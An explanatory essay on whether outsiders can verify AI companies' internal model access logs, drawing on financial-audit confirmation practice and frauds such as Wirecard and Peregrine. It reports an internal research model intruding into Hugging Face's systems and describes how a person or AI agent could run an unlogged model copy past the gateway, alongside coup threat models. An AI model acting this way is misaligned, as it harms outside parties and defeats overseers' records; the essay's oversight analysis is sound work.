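# Can anyone outside an AI company confirm its access logs? What financial audits have that AI audits lack

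## What would an audit of access to AI models have to establish?

An access audit is an outside check of who used an AI company's models or model weights, when, for what purpose and with what permission. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computer chips can run the model. Access auditing borrows from financial auditing, where an outside firm checks a company's accounts, for example by asking its bank about the balance. In an access audit, the auditee (the company under audit) is an AI developer, and the auditor checks its access log, the company's own list of each use of a model or its weights.

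Much of the use that worries people happens inside the company, with models the public has not yet seen or never will. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in-house from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The blogger thezvi adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company meant it for internal use only.

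### What counts as access

The most common kind of access is a query, in which an employee or customer sends the model a request and gets an answer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes customer access as tiered, metered and logged, through interfaces that allow little beyond queries. Staff sometimes have more access than customers, and may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) or change which other tools the model can use.

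Developers also keep versions without the usual refusals, called "helpful-only" models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model always complies, even with harmful requests, and is not available to the public. There are good reasons to have one. Anthropic, for instance, has run safety tests on helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview to see what the model could do without its safeguards. An auditor therefore learns very little from the existence of an unrestricted model, and needs to know who used it and for what.

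An audit would also have to cover access to the weights. Someone with the right permissions can copy them or alter them through further training, called fine-tuning. Stix and colleagues note that fine-tuned offshoots of a model can be difficult to track. Copying may leave only a single event to record, because every later use of a copy taken outside the company happens on machines that the company neither owns nor logs. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report who can reach the weights of retired models as well, if those models are still highly capable.

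The number of people with any of this access varies, and outsiders mostly do not know it. Stix and colleagues describe a range from the whole company, perhaps including contractors, to selected teams, to a few leaders or the chief executive alone. They also include a group with no counterpart in older kinds of audit: AI systems that use other AI systems, with or without human supervision. An auditor who asks who used a model may be given the name of a program, and then has to ask who started it.

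### Why outsiders care

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most dramatic case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. They argue that if everyone had such systems, different groups could keep each other in check. But they expect access to narrow, first to a few companies as costs rise, and then to a few people within each company.

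The second narrowing is the one that bears on access logs. When the three wrote, many employees of AI companies could use powerful internal models, including helpful-only versions. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict access, but the restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use and give an unremarkable reason, such as productivity or lower legal liability. Senior people also influence who gets the chips, and a model generally does better work with more chips. Once AI systems do most of the research, there may be few colleagues left to notice how senior people use them.

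Some of the remedies Forethought proposes come close to describing what an access audit would do. It suggests putting unrestricted models behind interfaces that log and monitor use, or requiring several people to approve that use, and insists that such measures hold against even the most senior insiders. It also wants trusted outsiders to know who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute, and independent auditors to have enough access to verify what the company tells them.

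The coup is a conjecture and, according to the paper, depends on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. The paper also acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards along the way, and access logs are one of those safeguards.

The case for an access audit does not depend on the possibility of a coup, though. Delaney and colleagues are concerned with any employee or contractor with privileged access who might misuse it out of grievance, ideology or loyalty to a foreign government. Such a person could sabotage the company's research, steal the model weights, or use a model to help develop a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. Anthropic lists preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" among its safety goals. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, the company acknowledged that defending against sophisticated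 insiders would take more investment in security than it had made by then.

### The access log

A useful log entry gives the account, the time, the model version, the request and the approval. In an invented example, account 417 sent a request at 14:02 on a Tuesday to the helpful-only version of the newest model, under an approval that a team leader had given the week before. An auditor can ask the team leader to confirm or deny the approval, compare the request with the account holder's duties, and check the model version to see whether refusals were on. The account is weaker evidence of who sent the request, since two people can share one and an AI agent can have its own.

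The company's own software writes the log entries. Typically, a program between the user and the model checks what the account may do, passes the request along and adds a line to the log. The log therefore covers only what passes through software that the company's employees have set up to record it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) recommends that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are, and what safeguards apply, including interaction logging. These disclosures would be worthwhile, but they would come from the same company that keeps the log.

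Security specialists have long known that people whose actions are logged sometimes control the log. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4)*, an online copy of a rule from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that users with privileged access who are themselves under audit may stop the recording or change the records. NIST's remedy is to let only a subset of privileged users manage the logging. This helps a good deal against an engineer with a grudge, but less against an executive, who may be the boss of the employees managing the logging.

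A related NIST requirement, listed by CSF Tools as *03.03.08*, calls for protecting a log's settings as well as its entries. A wrong setting can stop the logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and chatted with its models. Roughly 50,000 people had that access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

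The case is instructive partly because nothing in that account suggests that anyone meant to hide anything. One setting left an eleven-month gap in the record at Anthropic, a company that publishes long reports on its own risks. Anthropic could still give a figure for the number of exchanges afterwards, so presumably some other trace of the traffic survived.

### Occurrence, completeness and integrity

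An auditor can question several things about a record, and each calls for a different test. Financial auditors have standard names for two of them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets US standards for the auditors of listed companies. Its *AS 1105* distinguishes occurrence, the claim that recorded transactions took place, from completeness, the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should. Information security adds a third, integrity, which means that nobody has changed the record since it was written.

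An office visitors' book illustrates occurrence, integrity and completeness. Suppose the book shows that a plumber signed in at ten on Tuesday. Occurrence means that the plumber really came, which an auditor could probably confirm by calling the plumber. If the plumber's departure time now reads 5 p.m. in a different ink from the rest of the line, the book has an integrity problem. If someone else came in by the side door and never signed, the book is incomplete. An auditor could read the whole book without learning about that visitor, because there is no entry to check.

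The same holds for an access log, and a little arithmetic shows how sharp the difference is. Say that 1 percent of the entries in a very large log are false, and that the auditor can recognise a false entry on checking it. If the auditor draws 300 entries at random, the chance of catching at least one false entry is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or about 95 percent. Now say that every entry is true but that 1 percent of the real events have no entry. The chance that a sample of 300 will turn up a missing one is zero. It is still zero if the auditor checks the entire log, because the missing events were never in the pile from which the sample came.

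A test of completeness therefore has to start with evidence of an event from outside the log, which the auditor can then try to match to an entry. The PCAOB says that the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor's procedure tests for overstatement or understatement. Hidden use of an AI model is an understatement, so checking existing entries, however carefully, is the wrong test for it. That check is suited to overstatements, such as padded expense claims.

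A log's integrity does not prove its completeness, although people easily confuse the two. If someone deletes an entry, the log loses both, and a good technical safeguard may reveal the deletion. If nobody ever wrote the entry, the log is incomplete but can still be intact.

When auditors rely on information that a company has produced, the PCAOB requires them to test either whether it is accurate and complete or the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. Testing the controls is reasonable when the worry is clerical error, but less so when the worry is a senior insider, who may be able to direct the software and staff that make up those controls. Delaney and colleagues would have each company report whether it logs all interactions with its internal models, so the claim that the logs are complete would come from the company being audited.

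### The missing week

Suppose a senior insider runs an unrestricted internal model on 1,000 AI chips for one week, and the access log has no record of the run. The run uses 168,000 chip-hours (1,000 chips for 168 hours each). Every entry in the log is genuine and unaltered, so the log passes on occurrence, but it fails on completeness. Someone may have removed the missing entry, or it may never have existed. The second case is harder for an auditor because the log then passes on integrity too.

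The insider in the example might have used the model to develop a weapon, plan a political strategy or run an unauthorised but harmless experiment. The use may not have broken any rule, because a chief executive may have every right to use the model. If the log had an entry, an auditor could at least ask about the purpose and the approval, but without one the auditor would not know there was anything to ask about.

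In a variant that uses less computing power, the same insider only sends queries to a model that is already running for everyone. No chips are set aside, the queries are a tiny share of the day's traffic, and the log again has no record of them. The effects could be just as serious, because a short series of answers from a model that never refuses might be all that someone intending harm needs. This variant is also likely to be much harder to detect. A method that would expose the missing week may be useless for finding the missing queries, so any proposed source of evidence has to be tested against both cases.

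An outside auditor would have to establish whether entries are missing from the company's access log. The log alone is not enough, because a company with a week of unlogged use and a company without one could hand over identical logs. For the same reason, an honest company cannot use its log to prove that nothing is missing. The auditor needs evidence from outside the log, preferably evidence that the people whose use is in question do not control.

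## How do financial auditors confirm a balance, and when does it fail?

Financial auditors routinely get evidence from outside a company's books by writing to someone who does business with the company. Most often they ask its bank about an account balance. Auditors call this confirmation, and the third party who answers is the confirming party. The current US rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

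The procedure is based on a ranking of evidence in AS 1105, the PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence. Under that standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that someone passes along, and an original document is better than a copy. A bank's letter to the auditor meets all three criteria, so it is better evidence than a scanned bank statement that the finance department emails to the auditor, even if the same bank issued both.

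The ranking holds only "in general", because reliability also depends on the circumstances. Several of the worst accounting frauds involved documents that only appeared to be outside evidence.

### A letter to the bank

Suppose a company's books show $40 million in a bank account on December 31, and the auditor wants to know whether the money is there.

The auditor first chooses which accounts to ask about. The PCAOB explained its thinking on this choice in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2023), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. An auditor might pick accounts with large balances or many transactions, accounts that the company opened or closed during the year, or all of them. Management sometimes asks the auditor to leave one out. If the request is unreasonable, the auditor has to tell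 the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, and may treat the request as a possible sign of fraud.

Next the auditor needs the bank's address. The company typically supplies it, so some auditors compare it with the street address or email domain on the bank's website. The PCAOB requires auditors to make sure that requests are properly addressed, but lets them choose how. One commenter on the draft rule thought this duty was pointless because it would not deter anyone intent on deceiving the auditor. The PCAOB kept it, and the Peregrine fraud, described below, suggests that this was the right decision.

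The auditor can state the balance in the request and ask the bank to agree or disagree, or leave a blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may produce better evidence, because a clerk can agree to a printed figure without looking it up. But it takes more effort to answer, so fewer forms may come back.

The auditor then sends the request directly to the bank, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. Nobody at the company may select the items, send the requests or collect the replies, because the PCAOB is concerned that someone could intercept or alter a message on the way. The restriction also applies to the company's internal auditors. Many internal auditors objected that it called their competence and objectivity into question. The PCAOB replied that it had not meant to do that, but kept the restriction.

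The auditor has to consider whether a reply is genuine. Warning signs include a reply from an address other than the one the request went to, a missing signature, and no copy of the original request. The reply must also be in writing. If a bank officer confirms the $40 million by telephone, the auditor has to count the call as no response, even if there is a video recording of it. The recording might still have some value as other evidence.

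Suppose the bank writes back that the balance is $31 million. The PCAOB calls any such difference a confirmation exception. The auditor has to work out whether the accounts are wrong, the company's controls are weak, or both. Some exceptions have innocent explanations. In one example from the SEC notice, a customer reports owing $18,000 on a $20,000 invoice because it overpaid a different invoice by $2,000 and applied the excess to this one. Even then, the auditor should generally look at outside documents, such as the customer's payments, before accepting the explanation.

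If the bank does not answer, the auditor follows up. If the bank sends its answer to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask for it again, because a reply that has passed through the company does not count. If no reply arrives, the auditor turns to what the PCAOB calls alternative procedures. These could include viewing a cash balance on the bank's secure website or, for money that customers owe, checking their later payments or shipping documents.

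An auditor can leave a few small items unresolved, but must assume they are wrong. Suppose an auditor writes to customers about 50 invoices and can get no evidence on three. The auditor must treat those three as entirely false and project that error across all the invoices the sample came from. The three can stay unresolved only if the result would not change the auditor's overall evaluation.

All of these are positive requests, in which the auditor asks for a reply whether or not the recipient agrees. In a negative request, the auditor asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Negative requests let auditors cover thousands of small accounts with little work, but a recipient who doesn't reply may have checked the figure and agreed with it, or may have thrown the letter away unopened. The PCAOB therefore no longer accepts negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own. They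 can supplement other tests, for instance where the risk is low and the auditor has good reason to expect few disagreements.

### Portals, passwords and the new rule for cash

The letter is often electronic now. Many US banks, and a growing number elsewhere, answer auditors only through an intermediary, a firm that runs a secure channel between them. This makes interception harder, but the auditor then has to learn how the intermediary protects messages, determine whether those protections work, and find out whether the company under audit could override them, for example through ownership or a contract. If it could, the auditor must not use that intermediary.

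When a confirmation passes through an intermediary, auditors often rely on another auditor's report on the intermediary's controls. PCAOB staff found that some auditors had not evaluated these reports sufficiently or had not considered what period they covered.

The auditor can also look at the bank's records directly instead of asking the bank to confirm the balance. The PCAOB considers this at least as persuasive as a confirmation, because the auditor sees the information first-hand. If the bank issues read-only credentials to the auditor, the auditor can use them instead of a confirmation. If the company lends its own password, or an employee signs in while the auditor watches, the screen might look the same, but the company controls how the auditor gets there. The PCAOB lists this kind of access only among the fallbacks for when confirmation has failed. In either case, the auditor has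 to be sure that the website is the bank's.

The old standard, which dated from the early 1990s, presumed that auditors would confirm what customers owed but did not cover cash, although many larger firms already recommended or required bank confirmations. The new standard requires auditors to either confirm cash or look directly at an outside source's records wherever cash is a significant account.

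Several audit firms objected to having a default procedure, arguing that auditors should choose whatever works best for the risk at hand. Some commenters also warned that the rule would raise unrealistic hopes of catching fraud. In a partial concession, the PCAOB dropped a paragraph stating that confirmation is generally more persuasive than other procedures alone where there is a risk of fraud, and shifted the emphasis from the procedure to the source of the evidence. This seems right, because auditors have followed the procedure and still received forgeries.

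### McKesson & Robbins

Auditors have had a duty to confirm what customers owe since 1939, as a result of a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company. Its balance sheet at the end of 1937 showed about $25.8 million due from customers and $44.3 million of inventory. About $9 million of the customer debts and $10 million of the inventory did not exist, according to a confidential letter that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members while hearings on the case were still under way. The alleged culprits were the president, the assistant treasurer and the head of the stock department, who were brothers living under assumed names, and a fourth brother outside the company. They had invented a foreign trade in crude drugs.

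The auditors, Price Waterhouse, spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They inspected invoices, shipping notices and monthly statements from Manning & Company, supposedly a Canadian financial house that collected the money, but they did not write to the customers. According to Baxter's *McKesson & Robbins* (1999), Price Waterhouse had agreed when it accepted the audit in 1924 not to contact debtors or physically examine the inventory. The auditors testified that they later raised the matter with the president, who asked them not to write. They also thought letters were unnecessary, because the foreign accounts seemed to be in excellent condition and a sales agent, which turned out to be another dummy company, had guaranteed losses up to $900,000.

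The auditors did obtain confirmation of the drugs that five Canadian suppliers were supposedly storing for McKesson. Letters from the suppliers stating the quantities came by mail, directly to the auditors' offices. The letters now appear to have been forgeries, and the suppliers were dummies run by someone working with the company's officials. The auditors had bypassed the company, as today's rules require, but the replies still came from the fraudsters.

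The American Institute of Accountants responded within the year. Its first statement, issued in October 1939 and collected in *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), made writing to debtors generally accepted procedure wherever it was "practicable and reasonable" and the sums were significant. Auditors also had to attend the counting of inventory. Rather defensively, the institute maintained that existing methods had, with very few exceptions, proved sufficient, and it warned businesses of the extra cost.

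Letters to the customers would probably have exposed the fraud, because there were more than 700 crude-drug balances and forging that many replies is much harder than forging five. The letters might still have failed, since the company would presumably have supplied the addresses and the brothers had already shown that they could produce convincing documents.

### Why a bank is a good witness

One advantage a real bank has over the Canadian suppliers is that it keeps its own books for its own purposes. When a company deposits $1 million, the company records an asset and the bank records a debt, because the bank now owes the company that money. Anyone who wants to fake the balance has to falsify both records or keep the auditor from seeing the bank's.

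The bank also has money at stake, which gives it a reason to keep the figure right apart from helping the auditor. If it confirms $40 million when the true figure is $31 million, it has stated in writing that it owes its customer $9 million more than it does. If it confirms too little, the customer will complain.

It also helps that a large bank does not depend on any one customer. PCAOB staff guidance quoted in the SEC notice warned that people at the confirming party may be more susceptible to pressure to falsify documents when the company under audit is its only customer or a significant one. McKesson's suppliers were an extreme case, since they existed only as part of the fraud.

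A bank's confirmation can still be false because an employee can collude with the customer, a risk that auditing standards acknowledge. Banks also know some facts better than others. A bank that holds shares for a company can confirm that it holds them, but may not know what they are worth. It can usually report that money left an account on a certain day, but not whether the payment was for an honest purpose.

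### Wirecard, Satyam and Peregrine

Wirecard was a German payments company worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. On June 22, 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion was missing, according to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The company had claimed the money was in escrow accounts, where a third party holds money on someone else's behalf.

Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reports that between 2016 and 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and from a trustee to verify funds at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. EY would presumably have learned this years earlier if it had asked OCBC directly. In 2019 Wirecard said that the balances had moved to the Philippines, and showed EY statements from accounts there.

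EY nearly discovered the problem in 2016. According to The Irish Times (2023), the first reply from the trustee, Citadelle, did not confirm €150 million that Wirecard had reported. Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. It arrived the same day in an email to Wirecard. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, later told a Munich court that in subsequent years he had faked bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name.

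The 2016 episode shows why the PCAOB has strict rules about exceptions and about who receives a reply. An outside source gave an answer that did not fit, the company explained the difference, and a better answer then arrived through the company. AS 2310 is a US standard that did not yet exist in its current form, and Wirecard's shares were not registered in the United States. But an auditor following the current rules would have had to treat both the company's explanation and the answer that came through the company as warnings.

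Trustee letters also served as evidence of Wirecard's sales. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* describes a German parliamentary special investigator's finding that much of the revenue from Asian partner companies appeared to have been "validated only indirectly", through confirmations from those partners and the trustee. The second set of letters added little to the first because the same few parties confirmed both the sales and the cash they had supposedly produced.

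Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new public-interest clients for two years. Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work* reports that the decision covered the 2016 to 2018 audits of Wirecard and that APAS also penalised five individual auditors. An APAS review published in April 2024 found "grave" and "repeated" violations of professional duties, according to PYMNTS. To end the proceedings, EY dropped its appeal but said it did not agree with every finding, The Irish Times (2024) reports.

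In January 2009 the chairman of Satyam, an Indian software company, confessed to a fraud that included more than $1 billion of invented cash, supposedly held at real banks. In April 2011 the PCAOB issued an order against the auditor, Price Waterhouse Bangalore, and the firm and its Indian affiliates paid $7.5 million to settle with US regulators. The SEC notice cites the order as an example of auditors failing to keep proper control of the confirmation process, follow appropriate procedures for the sums that customers owed, and respond adequately to contradictory evidence from confirmations.

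That last failure is the most discouraging because choosing a better confirming party would not fix it. Contradictory evidence means that at least some outside answers had reached the auditors and did not match the books, and the auditors did too little about the mismatch.

Peregrine Financial, a futures broker in Iowa, collapsed in July 2012 with more than $200 million of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, confessed to having forged bank statements for almost twenty years. When auditors began mailing confirmation forms to the bank, he rented a post office box and listed it as the bank's address on the forged statements. When the forms arrived there, he typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed them back.

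The auditors had sent the letters and received the replies themselves, but they had never been in touch with the bank, which was real and had accurate records. The fraud collapsed while the industry's self-regulator, the National Futures Association, was moving to an electronic system that would send requests directly to the bank. An electronic channel is no guarantee, since Wasendorf had also forged online statements, but he could not have used a post office box to intercept those requests.

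### What inspectors find

Ordinary audits fall short in similar ways. PCAOB inspectors have found auditors who did not consider checking where an electronic reply had come from, did too little when no reply arrived, or used negative requests where the risk was not low. Some had let company staff send the requests or receive the answers. The PCAOB gives no figure for how common these problems are, but it found them at both small and large firms and cited them as a reason for rewriting the standard.

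In several cases, the SEC has also alleged that the company was engaged in widespread fraud that proper confirmation might have uncovered. More often, it alleged that auditors failed to follow up when replies were doubtful or never came.

A careful auditor may also get no reply. Several commenters told the PCAOB that most third parties have no legal obligation to respond. Many banks and companies now advise customers to ignore unexpected messages about their accounts because they may be fraudulent, and some large retailers and defence contractors have policies against answering confirmations. An older research review cited in the SEC notice found anecdotal evidence and some studies suggesting that response rates were falling. Confirmation depends on third parties being willing to reply, and banks are unusual in having a routine for doing so.

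### The account nobody named

McKesson, Wirecard, Satyam and Peregrine all claimed assets that they did not have. Confirmation is well suited to such claims because the auditor can ask whoever is named in the false entry. Wirecard's books listed money at OCBC, and OCBC could have told the auditor that it did not hold that money.

Suppose a company has a real account that does not appear in its books. The auditor writes to the twenty banks on the company's list, and all twenty confirm their balances to the cent. A twenty-first bank holds the hidden account and would report its balance accurately, but the auditor never writes to it. The twenty replies are good evidence about the accounts on the list but no evidence about the hidden one.

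The company normally supplies the list, so the auditor has to test whether it is complete, separately from confirming what is on it. Confirmation can help a little with completeness, because the PCAOB has auditors consider asking each bank about its other dealings with the company, such as loans, credit lines and guarantees. The answers might reveal a forgotten debt at a bank on the list, but not at a bank missing from it, because the auditor doesn't send that bank a request.

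Auditors do better when they can write to someone who would lose by being left out of the records. The PCAOB says confirmation can test whether a company has recorded all its debts and unpaid bills. A supplier whom the company owes $500,000 will object to a statement that it owes $50,000. Auditors of banks have used negative requests in much the same way. A bank that wants to look healthier might understate what it owes its depositors, and a depositor who sees a balance of $200 instead of $2,000 has a strong reason to write back.

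In one example from the SEC notice, managers tell the auditor that a certain party is unlikely to reply, when their real aim is to hide how much the company owes it. An auditor therefore has to consider who suggested leaving a party out, and why.

Sometimes the hidden account leaves a trace elsewhere. A transfer from a known account to an unfamiliar bank gives the auditor another bank to write to, and payments after the end of the year can reveal bills that the company left out. This works only if the hidden account is linked to records the auditor can see. If money from an unrecorded sale went straight into an unrecorded account, the auditor may have nothing to follow.

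The missing week of AI use is the same kind of problem. Even if an outside party confirmed every recorded use of the model, the week would stay hidden, as the twenty-first account did.

### Five tests for a confirming party

These cases suggest five tests for anyone an auditor might ask to confirm something. AS 2310 covers three fairly directly, since it says the auditor should choose knowledgeable parties, consider whether they are free from bias, and deal with them directly. The other two tests are whether the party has its own record and whether it can notice omissions. They follow from the reasons banks succeed at confirming balances and from the case of the hidden account.

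1. It knows the fact. OCBC knew whether an account existed at OCBC. The trustee could at best report what it had been party to. A confirming party may also know only half of what the auditor needs, such as the amount of a payment but not its purpose.

2. It keeps its own record. A party that looks up the answer in something the auditee gave it can only repeat what the auditee said. The record should also predate the question, since anyone can write a new one to match.

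3. It is independent. The auditee should not own it, run it or be able to lean on it. McKesson's suppliers failed completely, but a small firm that gets most of its income from the auditee could fail as well, without anyone forging anything.

4. The auditor can reach it without the auditee in between. This covers the address, the route and the reply. Peregrine's auditors controlled every step except the address, and that was enough to defeat them.

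5. It would notice what the auditee left out. The party needs to see the auditee's activity whether or not the auditee reports it, and needs either a reason to object or a record that the auditor can search for events missing from the auditee's.

An ordinary bank does well on the first four tests, but it passes the fifth only for business that went through that bank, and only if the auditor knows to ask. Financial auditors can often accept this limit because the frauds they worry about most tend to overstate what a company has, and other procedures help them look for what it owes.

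An access auditor has less room to compromise on the fifth test. A confirming party would need its own record of what the chips were doing to expose the missing week, and that record would have to be complete enough to show a week's work with no matching log entry. It would also need to see individual requests to find the missing queries. A party that saw only the use the company chose to log could pass every other test and still miss both the week and the queries.

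## Why does internal use of an AI model leave no outside party to ask?

When a company pays a supplier by bank transfer, a bank has to know because it moves the money, but an employee's use of an internal AI model usually requires nothing from anyone outside the company. The invented request from account 417 to the helpful-only model, for example, passes through several computer systems within seconds. Most of them record something about it, and nearly all of those records belong to the company.

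### From sign-in to log entry

The employee first signs in. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives an unusually detailed public account of this step. OpenAI used Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, for its research computers. Microsoft therefore records who signed in and when, and has its own copy from the start. OpenAI's administrators can download the record but presumably cannot change Microsoft's copy.

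Next, some software checks whether account 417 may use this model. OpenAI built its own service for this, AccessManager, which sends each access request to approvers named in a policy. Access to storage that holds model weights takes more than one approver, and permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. A more recent job notice, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, suggests that the company still develops the service in-house and is extending it to AI agents. The notice also mentions emergency access outside the usual rules, called "break-glass" access, which the company wants to keep exceptional. OpenAI's own engineers run AccessManager, so some of them can presumably alter its records, and there is no obvious reason for a copy to leave the company. The records also cover only permissions, so they can show that account 417 was allowed to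 use the model, but not whether or how often it did.

The request then reaches the gateway, the company's program that passes requests to the model and writes the access log. The engineers who maintain it can change what it records, and some staff may be able to bypass it. Kwon and Casper note that internal AI systems can have permission to write experimental code and launch training runs. A person or an AI agent with those permissions could probably start a separate copy of the model, and requests to that copy would never reach the gateway, which could easily explain the missing week.

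Behind the gateway, the model server loads the weights and computes an answer. These servers typically keep technical records, such as the length of each request and any errors, so that engineers can find faults. The company writes these records, can delete them, and has no routine reason to send them to anyone. The chip's sensors measure things like power draw, but they do not record who asked or why. The company collects these readings if it owns the chip, though a cloud provider may have some of them if the chip is rented.

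The reply goes back over the company's network. OpenAI's research environment blocked outgoing traffic by default, except to a short list of approved destinations. This is sensible protection against theft of the weights, but it also means an ordinary request leaves little trace on anyone else's systems. If the employee works from home over an encrypted connection, the internet provider can see that data is flowing but not what it contains.

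Finally, the gateway completes the log entry. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* suggests storing logs on a physically separate system and requiring two people to approve any deletion, but the same company usually owns both systems and employs both people. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to report whether they search their logs for unusual patterns, but such a search covers only the entries that are in the log.

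A company may also miss some of what its own models do. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring had focused on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI has since widened the coverage, and in August 2026 it was still improving its collection of security logs. The monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour by models, so it is not an access log. It uses roughly 20 percent of the computing power of the runs it covers, which gives any developer an ordinary reason to leave some use unmonitored.

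### A payment between two banks

Suppose the employee pays a builder $5,000 by transfer from one bank to another. Each bank has to record the payment in its own books, or its balances will be wrong.

A US federal rule, published online as eCFR's *§ 1020.410 Records to be made and retained by banks*, also requires the sender's bank to keep the sender's name and address, the amount, the date and the identity of the receiving bank for transfers of $3,000 or more. The receiving bank and any bank in between must keep the payment order. The rule excludes some transfers, including those made through cash machines and shop payment terminals, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a guide for US bank examiners.

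An auditor can reconcile the two banks' records by checking each against the other. Looking up the sending bank's entries in the receiving bank's records tests occurrence, meaning whether the recorded transfers happened. Looking up the receiving bank's entries in the sending bank's records tests completeness, because a transfer that the sending bank had deleted would still be in the receiving bank's records.

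The same rule exempts transfers between one person's accounts at the same bank. If the employee moves $5,000 from savings to a current account, no second bank keeps a record. An internal model request is similar but leaves even less outside evidence. The bank and its customer are separate parties, and the customer would notice if $5,000 vanished. With an internal request, the company employs the user, runs the model and keeps the log, so no one has an account balance that would reveal a request missing from the log.

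### Customers, sign-in providers and hosting partners

Some outsiders hold records of how people use AI models, and paying customers are the most numerous. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers of its Bedrock service, which offers models from several developers, log what they send to a model and what comes back. Customers who buy directly from a developer can keep similar records in their own software. These records may not exist when an auditor wants them, because, according to AWS's *Data retention*, the customer decides whether Bedrock retains prompts and outputs at all. Still, a customer who pays by usage has good reason to object to charges for requests it never made, so it is a reasonable party to ask for confirmation of its own use.

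A customer knows only about its own use. Even if fifty customers' records match the developer's log, internal use may not be logged correctly, because internal traffic can run under different settings. For example, a flag meant for internal use switched off logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Checks with paying customers would presumably have found nothing wrong.

When an employee signs in, a sign-in provider such as Microsoft records the user's name, the application, the time, the device, the network address and the city, but not the prompt, the model version or the reply. One sign-in may cover a single question or a full day's work, so a sign-in with no matching log entry is not suspicious in itself. Microsoft stores these records for only 7 to 30 days, depending on the customer's licence. By the time of an annual audit, most of the year's records would survive only if the company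 had saved its own copy, which would then be a company record like any other. In the case of the missing week, Microsoft might be able to confirm that the insider signed in that week, but the insider signed in every other week too.

A hosting partner knows much more about the use it handles. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies the model's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls. The developer cannot enter those accounts or see the logs, prompts or answers. AWS is therefore a very good outside witness to what happens on its copy. But the developer's staff use other copies, on machines the developer runs itself, and a model kept for internal use has no reason to be on Bedrock.

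Internal use can also accidentally leave evidence with an outside company. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model. Hugging Face could investigate because the model had reached its computers. When an employee asks an internal model for a plan and reads the answer on a screen, no other company has anything to investigate.

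### Two worlds with the same records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves, for a simplified model of an audit, that having no outside party to ask limits what any auditor can conclude, however skilled. The paper is about the actions of AI agents, such as sending emails, so applying its result to employees' access is an inference.

In the paper, a claim is auditable only if it names a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a file. A workable claim for an access audit might be that every use of the helpful-only model in March had prior approval under version 3 of the access policy. The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

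- Contradicted, if the records establish that a use covered by the claim broke the policy. Where the breach is a missing approval, the record of approvals has to be complete for the period.
- Supported, if there is evidence that the records captured every use covered by the claim, and each of those uses followed the policy.
- Undecidable in all other cases. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

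In the formal model, the audited party keeps its own records and may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen. An independent writer is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

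Now take two worlds, A and B. In A, every use of the model had approval. B is the same except that someone also used the model without approval, and no record shows it. Write R for the records in each world and f for the auditor's rule, which can depend only on the records. Then

if R(A) = R(B), it follows that f(R(A)) = f(R(B)).

The rule has to return the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in world B and "contradicted" would be wrong in world A, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable", which is Zhao's lemma.

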